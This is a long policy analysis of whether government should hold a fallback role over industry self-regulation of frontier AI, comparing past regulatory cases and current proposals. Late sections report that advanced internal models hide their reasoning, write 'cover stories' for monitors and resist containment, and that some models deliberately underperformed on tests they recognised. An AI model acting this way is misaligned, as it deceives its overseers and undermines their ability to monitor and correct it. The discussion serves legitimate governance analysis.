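A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, including its development and internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. Violations could carry penalties of $10 million a day. In the internal-use example, the government could therefore stop a dangerous test without first requesting a rule from industry or proving that an industry body had neglected its duty. But the threshold is high, because the bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

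The bill also avoids a weakness of the EU's rules for high-risk AI, where late technical standards led legislators to postpone the duties. A large developer would have to publish a framework and hire an auditor within a year of enactment. The bill itself lists what the framework must cover, so the duty would still apply if the under secretary missed the 180-day deadline.

In return, developers would gain protection from other kinds of government action. States could not impose their own transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on frontier developers. The bill's sponsors aim this clause at laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through emergency orders. This could prevent a repeat of June's export controls, at least where officials cited such a risk.

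### A stock exchange proposes its own rules

The Long-Term Stock Exchange, a small American exchange, has meanwhile taken a route that needs no new law. Stock exchanges are self-regulatory organisations, so they can write standards for their listed companies and submit those standards to the SEC. Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026) reported on 1 December that the exchange had proposed annual independent examinations of companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, along with public reporting on them.

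If the SEC approves the proposal, the exchange will have an enforceable industry standard under government supervision, which neither SAFA nor the White House accord can offer. But the supervisor would be the SEC, whose technical knowledge Thomas doubts, and the standard would apply only to companies listed on that exchange. Brokers have to join FINRA, but an AI developer that disliked the examinations could list its shares elsewhere.

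## How inaction is detected and who judges it: the cases compared

Thomas would let a supervisor replace an inadequate rule for frontier AI, but he does not define an adequate one or say what would require the supervisor to check. Earlier arrangements faced the same two problems. The three forms of inaction in the table are "no rule", "weak rule" and "not enforced". The lag is the time from the first public evidence of a failure to a binding government rule, unless the cell gives another end point.

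| Case | Inaction | What revealed it | Judge | Burden of proof | Fallback power | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European carmakers | Not enforced | Yearly emissions figures | European Commission | Not assigned | Propose a law | 46 |
| Nasdaq dealers | Not enforced | Academic study | SEC | On the SEC to punish the NASD, not to write rules | Punish the NASD, write rules | 32 |
| Grid: physical attack | No rule | Shooting, then press interviews | FERC | No need to prove failure | Order a standard | 19 |
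| Grid: winter | No rule | Freeze and blackouts | FERC | No need to prove failure | Order a standard | 126 |
| Pipelines | No binding rule | Audit, then ransomware | TSA | None in an emergency | Issue a directive | 29 |
| Peach Bottom reactor | Not enforced | Information sent to the NRC | NRC | No need to prove INPO had failed | Close the plant | Not measurable; one week from the tip |
| Responsible Care | Weak rule | Academic study | Nobody | Not assigned | None over the codes | – |
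| Table saws | Weak rule | Petition and injury data | CPSC, then courts | On CPSC | Write a rule | No rule after 269 |
| Australian codes | Weak rule | Review of drafts | eSafety Commissioner | On the industry | Write a standard | 16 |
| EU high-risk AI | No standards | Missed deadline | European Commission | On the Commission | Write specifications | 31, to the start of duties |
| White House accord | Not enforced | Hacks, then leaked emails | Nobody named | Not assigned | None in the accord | At least 4 |

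The length of each lag depends heavily on the start and end points. The 269 months for table saws run from the petition in April 2003 to the withdrawal of the proposed rule in September 2025, although the voluntary standard that CPSC considered too weak took effect only in 2010. The figure for high-risk AI runs to the day the duties begin, because the law already existed. Measured that way, Australia's lag would be 22 months instead of 16, and the carmakers' about 78 instead of 46.

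### Where the time went

Australia was one of the fast cases. On 9 February 2023 the eSafety Commissioner told the trade associations that their drafts were unlikely to pass. She refused two codes on 31 May 2023 and registered her own standards on 21 June 2024:

3.7 (judgment) + 12.7 (rule-making) = 16.4 months.

Winter preparation for power plants was the slowest case that ended in a rule. The freeze came in February 2011, and a staff report recommended winter preparation that August. NERC began work on binding rules only after a second report in July 2019, and FERC approved them in August 2021:

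6 (detection) + 95 (judgment) + 25 (rule-making) = 126 months.

Governments varied far more in how long they took to decide to act than in how long they then took to make a rule. Deciding to act took about 26 times as long for the power plants as it did in Australia, while rule-making took about twice as long. After the Metcalf shooting, FERC took almost 11 months to order a standard, which then took eight and a half months to draft and approve. The European Commission took about 19 months to declare the carmakers' pledge a failure, and the law took another 26 months. Apart from TSA's emergency directive, rules usually followed within one to two years or so of the decision to act.

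### Five signals of failure

A missing rule is easy to notice if somebody has said it should exist. Everyone could tell in May 2025 that Europe's standards for high-risk AI were missing, because the Commission had asked for them by the end of April. Before the Metcalf shooting, nobody had asked NERC for a standard on physical attacks, so NERC had not broken a promise or missed a deadline by not having one.

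A deadline is easy to check and leaves little room for dispute. But American experience with deadlines for government agencies suggests that a date alone has only a modest effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* reviews studies in which agencies missed far more deadlines than they met, although a deadline still sped up a rule by a few months on average. *Setting the Regulatory Agenda* (Bertelli and Doherty, 2019) points out that some required rules never appear. The R Street Institute's *Federal agencies missed half their congressional deadlines* (2015) found that agencies met fewer than half of the rule-making deadlines set by Congress but almost 80% of those set by courts. It suggests that agencies give court orders higher priority, often because the groups that sued keep watch. Courts may also set easier dates, since they usually get involved when a rule is already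 late.

A missed deadline shows only that a rule is missing, while a missed numerical target can also show that an existing rule does not work, provided the target is set at the right level and the figures arrive promptly. The carmakers' interim target was too easy, and the industry reached it three years early and then slowed down. Their figures also took up to 20 months to appear. Many safety problems have no such number, since a rare accident may not happen for years whether the rule is good or bad.

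An inadequate draft is the earliest warning, because the judge can read it before anyone relies on it. But calling a draft inadequate means little without a stated test. eSafety could point to what large companies already did or had promised, which made it hard for the associations to call the same measures unreasonable. FERC had no such benchmark for the word "widespread" in the physical security standard and spent months arguing with NERC over it.

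Failure to enforce is the hardest form of inaction to detect from outside, because the evidence is in the records of firms or the industry body. Christie and Schultz found the Nasdaq pattern in price quotes, and King and Lenox used a public register of factory emissions. Neither source was created to check on an industry body, so the researchers were partly lucky. Even with the price data, the SEC needed subpoenas to prove that Nasdaq dealers pressured one another. At Peach Bottom, the decisive information was that operators were sleeping in the control room, which no public data would have shown.

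The White House accord is weak on this point. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the accord's controls and audits are meant to give customers and the public confidence in the technology. But the audit reports go to a committee of the company's own board, so the public would have to rely on the company's word or a leak.

A disaster can reveal a failure even when officials have no benchmark and no access to records, and it is hard for them to ignore. It is also the most damaging way to learn about a failure, and it may not show which kind of failure occurred. After the Colonial attack, TSA could not easily tell whether its guidelines were too weak or companies had ignored them. A disaster also doesn't guarantee a response. FERC moved quickly once the Metcalf shooting became a political issue, but not after the 2011 freeze,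 which did far more harm to the public.

In several of the slow cases, officials had good evidence long before anyone acted. GAO had described the weaknesses of TSA's pipeline programme 29 months before the first directive. CPSC had counted tens of thousands of saw injuries a year. A duty to respond to what officials already knew would have helped more than further detection.

### Who judges

The industry body usually understands the problem best, but it has the most to lose by admitting failure. The NASD's Trading Committee discussed the quoting convention in 1990 and left it alone, but INPO gave Peach Bottom its worst rating 15 months before the NRC closed the plant. INPO was judging one badly run member, where an accident could have hurt all the others, while the NASD would have been judging a custom that benefited most of the dealers on its own committee. An industry body may therefore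 judge a single company well but be a poor judge of a practice the whole industry shares.

Supervising agencies are more independent, and some have considerable expertise. The SEC's investigators proved what the NASD had declined to investigate. But a supervisor that declares an industry body a failure may also be admitting its own failure. The SEC's Special Study had described similar practices in 1963, and the agency accepted some of the blame in 1996. A supervisor can also get used to letting industry go first. When FERC objected to the word "widespread", commenters suggested specific fixes, but FERC still thought it appropriate to let NERC propose a change "in the first instance", as NERC (2015) records.

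Australia gave the decision to one commissioner, and her case had the shortest lag of any in the table that ended in a new government rule. She had a dated draft in front of her, the power to replace it and nobody else to wait for. She had also told the associations publicly what she would do, so backing down would have damaged her credibility in the next round. But one example isn't enough to tell whether the speed came from the design or from the commissioner herself. A change of personnel can matter a great deal, as it did at the CPSC, where new leadership dropped the saw rule.

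Legislatures are better at setting a test in advance than at applying one. The STURDY Act listed what a furniture standard had to cover and gave the industry 60 days, and a binding rule followed within eight months. When a legislature has to decide whether an industry has failed and then write the rule itself, other business and political disagreement delay it. NERC's board approved legislative text in 1999, but Congress did not pass it until six years later, after a major blackout.

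Legislators may also prefer to threaten a law rather than pass one. Halfteck (2006), in *Legislative Threats*, argues that they increasingly use threats to make groups adopt their own rules, which reduces the state's traditional role and turns these groups into "islands of self-regulation". This saves legislative time, but it means nobody has formally decided what the group owes the public or who will check that it complies. Courts seldom settle these questions. According to *Ruling by bullying*, American standards for unlawful official pressure come from unusual cases in which a company resisted or an affected third party sued.

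Courts are the most independent judges in the table, but they have little technical expertise and cannot start a case themselves. They mostly check an agency's reasoning, as in the ruling on window cords, where the judges agreed the voluntary standard was inadequate but still struck down CPSC's rule.

Courts can sometimes order an agency to act, depending on how the fallback power is worded. In *Anglers Conservation Network v. Pritzker*, campaigners wanted the federal government to protect river herring and shad from overfishing. Regional councils draw up fishing plans, and the law said that the Secretary of Commerce "may" write one if a council failed to do so in time. According to the Congressional Research Service, the appeals court in Washington held that it could not compel the Secretary, because "may" creates no duty. Articles 41 and 56 of the AI Act use the same word for the European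 Commission's powers.

Replacing "may" with "shall" would help, but it would not guarantee a good rule or a quick one. American courts can order an agency to issue a rule but cannot dictate its content. If the law sets no deadline, most courts weigh several factors, including the length of the delay and the danger to health, and they often tolerate delays of two or three years. Even "shall" can be too vague. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a court refused to make the Interior Department finish a review of its environmental procedures, because the law required the department to review them but not to complete any particular review.

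No judge in these cases combined expertise, independence and willingness to act, which is a reason to split the work among several institutions. A legislature can set the test and the deadline, an agency with its own technical staff can apply the test, and a court can enforce the deadline. Under the carmakers' agreement, by contrast, the Commission judged the industry association's progress jointly with the association itself.

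### Acting too early and acting too late

A wrong judgment about inaction can lead government to step in too early or too late. If it steps in when the industry's own rule would have worked, it may impose unnecessary costs, replace a good rule with a clumsy one and discourage companies from writing rules in future. TSA's second pipeline directive had some of these faults, and the agency replaced it a year later. If government steps in too late, it can leave people exposed to a danger that the industry was never going to fix.

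A simple calculation shows how the two are related. Let q be the probability that the industry's rule is inadequate, E the cost of stepping in when it is adequate, and L the cost of staying out when it is not. Stepping in is the better choice when q × L is greater than (1 − q) × E, which means when

q > E / (E + L).

If an unnecessary rule does 100 units of damage and a missing one does 300, government should act once it is more than 25% sure that the industry's rule is inadequate. If both do the same damage, the threshold is 50%. If an agency must in practice be 80% sure before its rule can survive in court, that threshold would make sense only if an unnecessary rule did four times as much damage as a missing one.

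The threshold for government intervention depends on who bears the burden of proof. The CPSC bears it, so the voluntary standard stays in place when the evidence is in doubt, and the typical mistake is acting too late. Under the Australian codes, the industry associations had to satisfy the commissioner, so doubt led to a government standard, and the greater risk was intervening too early. Public consultation on her draft standards reduced that risk by giving companies a chance to correct her.

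The burden of proof also determines who has to gather the evidence, which may matter as much as the threshold. CPSC lost the window-cord case partly because it had poor data on the cost of custom blinds. The manufacturers knew this cost well, but they had no reason to help as long as CPSC had to prove its case.

In 1986, a California ballot measure, Proposition 65, reversed the burden of proof. Businesses must warn anyone they expose to listed toxic chemicals unless they can prove that the exposure poses no significant risk. For carcinogens, the state defines this as at most one extra cancer case per 100,000 people exposed over a lifetime. Karkkainen (2006), in *Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation*, explains that few factories could prove this on their own. They could avoid the uncertainty by staying below an exact exposure limit if a state agency had set one, so they had an unusual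 reason to give the agency data and defend its limits. California set nearly 300 limits, much faster than earlier regulation had.

One of the measure's authors credited it with an 85% fall in airborne carcinogens between 1988 and 1997, compared with 50% nationally. He was hardly a neutral observer, and other rules changed over the same period. Many companies responded to the burden placed on them by simply putting up warnings, and it is doubtful how much people learned from a notice on a factory fence or an advertisement in a newspaper.

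### Triggers that need no judge

Judgment was the least predictable stage, so one remedy is to remove it. With an automatic trigger, a consequence takes effect on a set date unless someone has produced an acceptable rule by then.

Karkkainen calls the strictest version a "regulatory penalty default". The idea comes from contract law, where Ayres and the legal scholar Robert Gertner noticed that courts fill some gaps in contracts with rules the parties would dislike. Their main example is an 1854 English case in which a mill had stopped because a shipper was late with a replacement crankshaft. The court refused to make the shipper pay for the lost profits because he had not known that a delay would cause them. A miller who wants protection therefore has to tell the shipper in advance how much a delay would cost. In regulation, an unwelcome default gives companies a similar reason to reveal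 what they know and propose something better.

The best-known example put pressure on an agency as well as an industry. By 1984 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had spent years failing to write standards for hazardous waste. Congress then set a date for each category of waste, after which it could not be disposed of on land unless it had been treated to EPA standards. The EPA met the deadline for every category. Waste companies would have suffered most from a ban, so they had good reason not to obstruct the work, and they supplied information. In the winter case, neither FERC nor the plant owners faced any consequence for letting ten years go by.

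Officials call such a clause a "hammer". Some hammers are milder than an outright ban. A 1990 law on food labels made the Food and Drug Administration's proposed rules binding if its final ones were late. The FDA understood this as a way to motivate everyone to settle the issues quickly instead of becoming "mired indefinitely in their complexity". Another law withheld part of an agency's budget until the rule was ready. Hammers appear to work better than ordinary deadlines, but the Congressional Research Service warns that they can produce hasty rules. In one case study, the agency neglected other duties and arguably had too little time for some of the science.

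The Clean Air Act applies a similar idea to the federal government and the states, and closely resembles a residual role. The EPA sets numerical limits for air pollution, and each state writes a plan to meet them. If a state submits no plan, or one that is incomplete or inadequate, the EPA must impose its own. Karkkainen reports that the vast majority of states had approved plans, and considers the scheme at least moderately successful. The process is slow, because a state has three years to submit its plan, and the EPA then has one year to rule on it and two more to write a replacement. A federal plan could therefore arrive six years after a new limit even if everyone met their deadlines.

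A federal plan need not be stricter than a good state plan. States wanted to avoid one mainly because they did not know what it would require and would lose control over decisions that affected local industry. In Australia, the threat of a government standard did not produce acceptable codes for messaging and storage, perhaps partly because the commissioner had explained her objections in detail and companies could roughly predict what her standard would contain. Her openness was fair to them, but it removed the uncertainty that made the threat of a federal plan effective.

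### How an industry can satisfy a trigger without solving the problem

An automatic trigger gives companies a reason to do whatever keeps it from going off. If it depends only on whether an industry rule exists, they can avoid it with a rule that requires almost nothing. Suppose a law imposes a government rule on 1 July unless the industry body has published its own. On 30 June the body publishes a single page that asks its members to take "appropriate precautions". This meets the deadline, so the government rule doesn't take effect, even though nothing has changed.

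The obvious remedy is to test the content too, but then someone has to judge it. The law can narrow this judgment. The STURDY Act required tests with full drawers and simulated carpet, so an engineer could check most of the standard against a list. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA first checks whether a plan is complete, which is fairly mechanical, and then judges whether it will achieve the numerical limits.

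Numbers can also be gamed. The EPA judges state plans mainly on information from the states, which have an incentive to forecast cleaner air than they will achieve. In 2003, 124 areas in 33 states still exceeded at least one limit, though optimistic forecasts were only one possible reason. An industry can negotiate an easy target at the start, as the carmakers did, or keep revising its standard so that the evidence always concerns an older version, as happened with window blinds.

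A more honest industry may still do only the minimum. *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat* (Suijs and Wielhouwer, 2019) models firms that can avoid stricter disclosure rules by voluntarily publishing more. The firms mostly publish just enough to deter regulation. Often this works only if some firms disclose more than others, which makes free riding a problem again. Just enough disclosure is all the public needs if the trigger for regulation is set at the right level, but if it is too low, the industry has little reason to go beyond it.

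The government can reduce the gain from an empty or late rule by publishing its own alternative at the start, as the food-label law in effect did. The industry body could still replace that text with something better, but if it did nothing, the government's text would take effect on the stated day. The agency would have to draft the text before it had the industry's help, and a poor draft would make the default harder to defend.

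Companies can also ask legislators to postpone the date, and a harsh default strengthens their case. EU legislators postponed the date for high-risk AI partly because the technical standards were late. Congress never had to decide whether to let the full ban on untreated waste take effect, because the EPA finished its standards on time.

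## Whether a residual role suits frontier AI safety

Congress could give the EPA years to write its hazardous-waste standards because the chemicals hardly changed in the meantime. Frontier AI changes within months, and developers do much of their riskiest work where outsiders can't see it. Even a well-drafted trigger for government action might therefore produce a rule too late, or never go off.

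### The case for an industry lead

Few people can test a frontier model in a scientifically valid way, and increasingly, most of them work in the private sector, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Thomas thinks a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, which government would struggle to pay.

Government procedure is also slow. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) supports a FINRA-style body because frontier AI "moves on a different clock than conventional federal rulemaking". The newspaper had published an argument for abolishing FINRA a year earlier.

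Technical rules can become outdated quickly. Several laws and proposals identify frontier models by the number of calculations used in training. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that a capability that takes one model 10²⁶ training calculations may take only 10²⁴ in a model designed to do more work each time it answers, for instance by trying a problem repeatedly. The second model would fall far below a 10²⁶ threshold. An industry body could change its threshold at its next meeting, whereas Congress would have to amend a statute.

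Developers also have a selfish reason to police one another. Trout expects that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island would damage the whole industry's reputation, and the same fear led nuclear operators to accept INPO's inspections. But Trout calls this a collective action problem, so free riding is as tempting for developers as it was for the carmakers. Their shared reputation therefore gives them more reason to set up a strict body than to obey it.

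Another argument is political. City Journal cites a poll in which most Democrats and most Republicans did not know which party had the better plan for AI, and concludes that self-regulation offers the best chance of sensible measures.

### The case against

Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects above all to companies deciding how much oversight they need. In *The empty national AI policy framework*, he writes, "Power does not regulate itself." In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026), he criticizes the White House accord for letting developers define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

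Expertise does not resolve this objection. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, argue that private companies can help fill a technical deficit but not a democratic one. An engineer may be able to estimate the chance of an accident, but whether the benefits justify that chance is a political choice. Wilkins (2026), in *Fear Itself*, wants workers and civil society to take part in that choice.

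Critics also expect capture. In *Financial Crises Teach Us …*, Steele (2026) warns against locking in a system that benefits a few incumbents and their investors. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares an industry-funded evaluator to the credit-rating agencies, which lost public trust in 2008 after taking fees from the companies whose debt they rated. Steele still accepts self-regulation as "a small part of a broader regulatory framework", as quoted in the Roosevelt Institute's *The Art of Evading Regulation* (2026).

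Competition makes voluntary restraint expensive. Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety* predicts a "race to the bottom" without enforceable standards that apply to everyone. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, share the concern. Drawing on seven American security regimes and on interviews, they rated four ways to get developers to protect their systems:

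| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | High |
| Conditions for selling to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with voluntary government help | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are the researchers' own judgements and cover only security. The researchers did not rate an industry body with a government fallback, which would probably fall between the first and third rows.

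Irreversible harm is a more basic problem. Table saws injured tens of thousands of people every year, so a late rule would still have protected people who had not yet been hurt. An AI system that helped someone release an engineered virus could do most of its damage at once. If government waits for proof that the industry's rules have failed, it may not get that proof until a disaster has happened.

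The threshold for government to step in, E / (E + L), falls sharply when a missing rule could be catastrophic. If the harm from an unnecessary rule (E) stays at 100, raising the harm from a missing one (L) from 300 to 9,900 lowers the threshold from 25% to 1%. People who disagree about AI regulation often disagree about L. Mitch and colleagues likewise say that strict government standards may be warranted if frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, and that a more moderate view of the risks may justify an industry-led approach.

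A residual role would be easier to defend if government could react in time, outsiders could see a failure, companies believed government would step in, and the rules reached everyone who mattered.

### Speed: 24 months of waiting

The response lag was 16 months for the Australian codes, 19 for physical attacks on the grid, 29 for pipelines and 32 for Nasdaq. These lags averaged 24 months, and these were among the quicker cases.

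In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) provide one measure of how much AI can change in that time. They tested how well models design experiments and interpret the results on eight AI research tasks. Each model chose the experiments, and the same separate coding agent ran them on a single graphics processor. They compared each model with the best attempt at each task from a group of 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits. A model that reached the best expert's score in half the computing time counted as twice as efficient.

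The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts. Among leading models, this efficiency had doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025. At that rate, it would double eight times during a 24-month lag, a 256-fold increase. The table compares this figure with others from the same study.

| Measure | Doubling time (months) | Growth over 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency, best estimate | 3.0 | 256-fold |
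| Efficiency, slow end of the 95% interval | 5.0 | 28-fold |
| Efficiency, fast end of the 95% interval | 1.7 | about 18,000-fold |
| Quality of the final result | 14.6 | about 3-fold |

The last row measures the quality of a model's final answer, regardless of how much computing time it took. That quality has improved steadily since 2023, without accelerating. The choice of measure therefore matters more here than the exact length of the lag.

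The 256-fold figure is a poor forecast. It extrapolates two years ahead from less than a year of data. It would also mean that a model could match 40 hours of the experts' work in about four minutes of computing time, and many useful experiments take longer than that to run. The tasks were easy to score, which real research often isn't. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, two models' efficiency fell by about half, although there were too few tasks for the result to be statistically significant. An AI reviewer classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a genuinely new component.

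Research efficiency doesn't measure danger either, since a model that wastes less computing time on experiments may be no better at deceiving its developers or breaking into a network. The comparison does support the narrower point that a rule started today could take effect after developers have replaced the models it was written for. This would matter a great deal for a rule about a particular test but very little for a duty to report accidents.

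A slow government would also be slow if it regulated directly, but a residual role adds the time industry gets to try first and the time an official needs to decide that industry has failed. For winter preparation of power plants, that added time came to almost eight years.

### Visibility: models that never leave the company

Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to make them safe enough to release (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described the models as difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Some feared that executives would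 choose profits over safety.

The companies did not dismiss the problem. OpenAI's spokesperson said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. Outsiders could not check how serious the danger was because the employees were anonymous and the models were secret.

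Outsiders found Nasdaq's quoting convention in published prices, but nobody publishes a comparable record of what AI models do inside a developer.

According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models have shown patterns of hiding their reasoning or writing a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. An AI company could therefore break its own safety rule without even its staff realising it.

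Current disclosure duties cover only part of this. California and New York require large developers to report critical incidents. California's SB 53 also requires them to send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the developers carry out those assessments themselves. At the federal level, neither CAISI nor the Commerce Department's export-control bureau has a mandate to receive compulsory incident reports, according to *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026).

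Scholars differ on how far European law covers AI systems used inside a company. Mehta considers internal tools that a company never intends to sell largely outside any formal regime. Ansari cites legal research finding that the AI Act applies to internal systems with only narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out in detail how the Act's duties apply when a model is in use.

Access for outside testers is weaker still. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, developers grant it at their own discretion, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement. If developers kept their best models for internal use, those models would never undergo pre-release testing.

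### Credibility: a threat that few expect

In the simple threat model, a government that openly opposes regulation lowers p, the probability of a rule. If the rule would cost companies 100 and p is 0.05, they will spend at most 5 to avoid it, so they won't fund a programme costing 20, however much the public would gain from it. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the accord will need to be backed by binding enforcement or federal oversight.

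A successful industry programme may lower p further. Hadfield and Freedman argue that self-regulation can weaken political support for binding rules by creating an appearance of accountability. The European paper and PVC industries faced the same weak pressure once their promises had prevented legislation.

In a Quinnipiac survey that Hadfield and Freedman cite, however, nearly 70% of more than 1,500 American adults thought government was not doing enough to regulate AI. Companies that expect a different Congress or president in a few years may already be preparing for stricter rules.

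In June, the administration used export controls against Anthropic, showing that it can act without a new law. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) describe a broader habit of governing technology through laws written for other purposes. They compare these laws to the quick fixes that programmers accept to meet a deadline, which make each later change harder. They want Congress to create a new expert agency.

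The history of stockbroking suggests that a residual role can also grow. The Cato Institute (2026) says the SEC has moved "from holding the shotgun behind the door to standing in the room". The SEC now determines more of the rules and reviews more of FINRA's decisions. Cato considers some of this growth justified. Companies that support a residual role because they want small government may therefore be disappointed, although the SEC's role took decades to grow.

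### Reach: developers and users outside the body

A membership organization can discipline only its members, and foreign developers have little reason to join an American one. The Council on Foreign Relations expects allies in Europe and Asia to be reluctant to accept an American, industry-funded body as the judge of international standards.

For now, a body of leading American companies would cover much of the frontier. Jaffe and Sherburn left three Chinese models out of their trend because none was at the frontier when it came out. But a developer outside the body can reach the same capabilities later, and the body's rules would not apply to it.

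Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to govern. A person who downloads one can retrain it to remove its built-in protections, and its developer cannot take the copy back. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of a model after training. The technology for 15 of them is already in commercial use, but they work only if whoever runs the model cooperates and its users are not very skilled. None was adequate against a highly capable state that ran the model itself.

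Government has the same difficulty with a copy of a model on somebody's home computer. But it can regulate cloud companies and set conditions for selling foreign models in its market, which an industry body can't do to non-members. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, want international rules. Until such rules exist, a developer that meets every American standard could lose customers to a competitor that meets none.

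### Four remedies and what limits them

**Incident reporting** would help the government see risks. Under Mehta's proposal, developers, outside testers and researchers would report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and attempts by a model to avoid oversight. A government clearinghouse would pass each report to a working group that was independent of the company concerned and already had a plan, such as cutting the model off from a network. This would help turn warnings into action, which did not happen after the 2011 freeze.

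However, companies can report only the problems they notice, and a company that looks hard for problems will have more to report than one that doesn't. If officials punish every report, they will encourage companies to look less carefully. Mehta proposes starting with a voluntary pilot, which would not cover companies that prefer not to report.

**A reserve power to halt a release** would make the threat of government intervention more credible without requiring a rule for every risk. It would work only if officials learned of the danger in time and were willing to use the power. It must also cover internal use, because a model can do damage without being on sale. The FRONTIER Act would cover both release and internal use, but only for an imminent catastrophic risk.

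Mehta would reduce the need for a fresh decision each time by automatically applying stricter controls to any model that crossed a danger threshold announced in advance. But some models have deliberately performed badly on tests they recognised, so a trigger that depends on one test could miss the models that most need those controls.

**A public testing team** would give government its own evidence. The law would have to guarantee the team access to every leading model, and that access would make it a target for foreign spies. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that there is no settled science of testing such models and that a certificate loses its value when the model changes. It wants industry to pay for shared testing equipment, and neutral funding that excludes AI companies to pay for defining what "safe" means.

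AI may make such a team cheaper to run. In *TasteVal*, an average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. But a small public team that relied on AI would be checking the companies' models with models those companies built.

**Compulsory insurance** would turn an insurer into a private monitor. Trout explains that ordinary lawsuits may not make a company careful enough, because it cannot lose more than it owns and so has little reason to prevent damage beyond that amount. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1% yearly risk of causing $1,000 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $1 billion. A $2 billion precaution that halved the risk would save the public $5 billion but the company only $0.5 billion, so the company would refuse it.

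If the law required $500 billion of cover and the insurer priced the risk accurately, the precaution would cut the yearly premium from $5 billion to $2.5 billion and pay for itself. Trout would limit the requirement to catastrophes, because customers and markets already punish many ordinary product faults. Trout also would not let a company meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owns.

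Finding $500 billion of cover would be very difficult, and a smaller policy would leave much of the gap unfilled. Insurers have few past AI disasters to base prices on. In other industries, some insurers have underpriced policies to win customers or encouraged superficial compliance. Hadfield and Freedman add that insurers can't price AI risk until the law makes clear who is liable. Even a well-priced policy only pays for harm after it has happened, so the benefit to safety depends on the monitoring.

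### Which duties could start with industry

Industry can reasonably go first where a mistake is reversible, outsiders can see the result and the best method changes often. Waiting for industry to fail is hard to defend where one failure could cause lasting harm, or where nobody outside the company would know about it. Most safety work involves both kinds of duty:

| Duty | Who should start | Reason |
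|---|---|---|
| Develop better tests | Industry | Methods change quickly, and public testers can compare them |
| Share technical fixes | Industry | Companies understand the fixes and have something to gain |
| Report serious incidents, including internal ones | Government | Outsiders may never notice a missing report |
| Give public testers access | Government | Without it, government cannot judge whether industry has failed |
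| Contain models during dangerous tests | Government sets the result, industry the method | An escape may be impossible to reverse |
| Protect model weights from theft | Government sets the result, industry the method | Nobody can recall a stolen copy |
| Stop a dangerous model | Government, if the company does not | The company loses money by stopping |

A residual role therefore suits the first two duties well. It could also work for the methods in the fifth and sixth if binding minimum results apply from the start. It is self-defeating for reporting and access, because government needs the information to decide whether to step in.

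Hadfield and Freedman propose a similar division, a version of Hadfield's earlier plan for licensed private regulators. Freedman's organisation, Fathom, published their proposal. A bill in Ohio would reward developers that let a licensed body verify their safety. If someone sued such a developer, the court would presume that it had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. The presumption could attract careful companies, but it could also protect a company whose verifier had missed the main danger.

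### Could early rules fix the wrong practices in place?

Opponents of early rules reply that nobody yet knows which safety practices work. For example, a regulator might have required developers to read their models' written reasoning, which researchers long treated as a safety net. If Mills's sources are right about models that hide their reasoning, companies would now be paying for a check that could give them false confidence, and they might have neglected better ones. Large developers could also afford an outdated requirement more easily than a new competitor.

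This is a good argument against writing detailed methods into law. TSA had to replace its second pipeline directive after a year, even though pipeline security was much better understood than frontier AI. The argument is weaker against duties to report incidents or admit testers, which don't require companies to adopt any particular safety technique and would help government learn which techniques work.

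Such duties can still go wrong if the law defines "incident" poorly, which could leave officials with too many trivial reports or exclude a new kind of failure. Mehta proposes reviewing the reporting categories at least once a year and allowing emergency changes in between. Congress could also set an expiry date for the technical parts of a law. That would limit the damage from a bad rule, but it would also give companies a regular chance to get rid of a good rule they disliked.
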